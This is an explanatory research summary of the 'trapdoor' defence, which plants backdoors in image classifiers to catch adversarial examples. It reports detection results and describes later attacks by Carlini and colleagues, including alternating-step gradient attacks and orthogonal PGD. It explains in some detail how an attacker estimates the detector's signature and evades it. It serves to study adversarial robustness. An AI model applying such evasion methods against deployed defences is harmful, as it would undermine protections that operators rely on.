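If a backdoor offers attackers an easy route to its target label, a defender can plant one deliberately and detect the attacks that use it. Shan, Wenger and colleagues call such a backdoor a trapdoor in *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019). To protect one label, they blended a 6 × 6 pixel square into training images at 10% strength, which changes no value by more than about 25 steps, and trained the model to give those images that label. They also recorded a signature, the average activations that the trapdoor produces just before softmax. At test time, the detector measures the angle between an input's activations and the signature, and flags the input if the angle is small.

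The linear example shows why a search for the smallest change should find the trapdoor. The margin's gradient is (3, 4), the target trails by 5 logits, and the shortest perturbation is (0.6, 0.8), of length 1. Suppose the trapdoor adds a strong response, (8, −6), perpendicular to that gradient. The gradient becomes (11, −2), and the shortest perturbation becomes (0.44, −0.08), which is less than half as long and points mostly in the trapdoor's direction.

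Shan and colleagues tested six attacks that took no account of the defence. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector caught these shares of the Carlini–Wagner examples:

| Dataset | Trapdoor for one label | Trapdoors for all labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.0% | 96.8% |
| Traffic signs | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 94.0% |
| YouTube faces | 97.5% | 98.7% |

Protecting every label lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.04 percentage points. Detection stayed between 97% and 100% as the attack's confidence parameter, κ, rose from 0 to 100, while the detection rate of an earlier method based on the local geometry of activations fell below 2% at κ = 50. Shan and colleagues suggest that a high-confidence search is less likely to stop in a poor local minimum, and so more likely to reach the trapdoor.

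They also considered attackers who knew of the trapdoors. In their tests, Carlini–Wagner examples made on the original clean model never worked on the trapdoored one. This blocks the obvious plan of attacking a clean copy, but the trapdoored model may still have other weaknesses. In the linear example, the old perturbation (0.6, 0.8) still works, since 11 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 = 5, and it has no component along the trapdoor. An attacker who can use a perturbation of length 1 can therefore avoid the trapdoor.

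Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, did much the same to the basic version of the defence. He first used gradient descent on a weighted sum of the classification loss and the similarity to the signature, staying within the original L∞ limit of 8/255. This lowered the detector's AUC to 0.46. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random adversarial example a higher suspicion score than a random clean image, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

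The weight was hard to set, with 5 too small, 10 too large and 8 about right. Carlini therefore replaced the sum with alternating steps. While the image still had its correct label, the attack raised the classification loss, moving only in directions that left the similarity roughly unchanged. Once the label was wrong, it reduced the similarity. The AUC dropped to 0.02, meaning the detector generally rated adversarial examples as less suspicious than ordinary images, and it caught none of them at a false-alarm rate of 10%. The work took two and a half hours. The attacker doesn't need the signature, because the average activations of ordinary adversarial examples give a good estimate of it.

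This was a partial break because Shan and colleagues had by then amended the defence to use more trapdoors per label and compare only a random subset of neurons each time, and Carlini didn't test that version. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021), which Carlini co-wrote, attacked a version with random neurons. At a false-alarm rate of 5% and an L∞ limit of 0.01, its modified PGD succeeded on every image, compared with the 2% attack success rate first reported for the defence.
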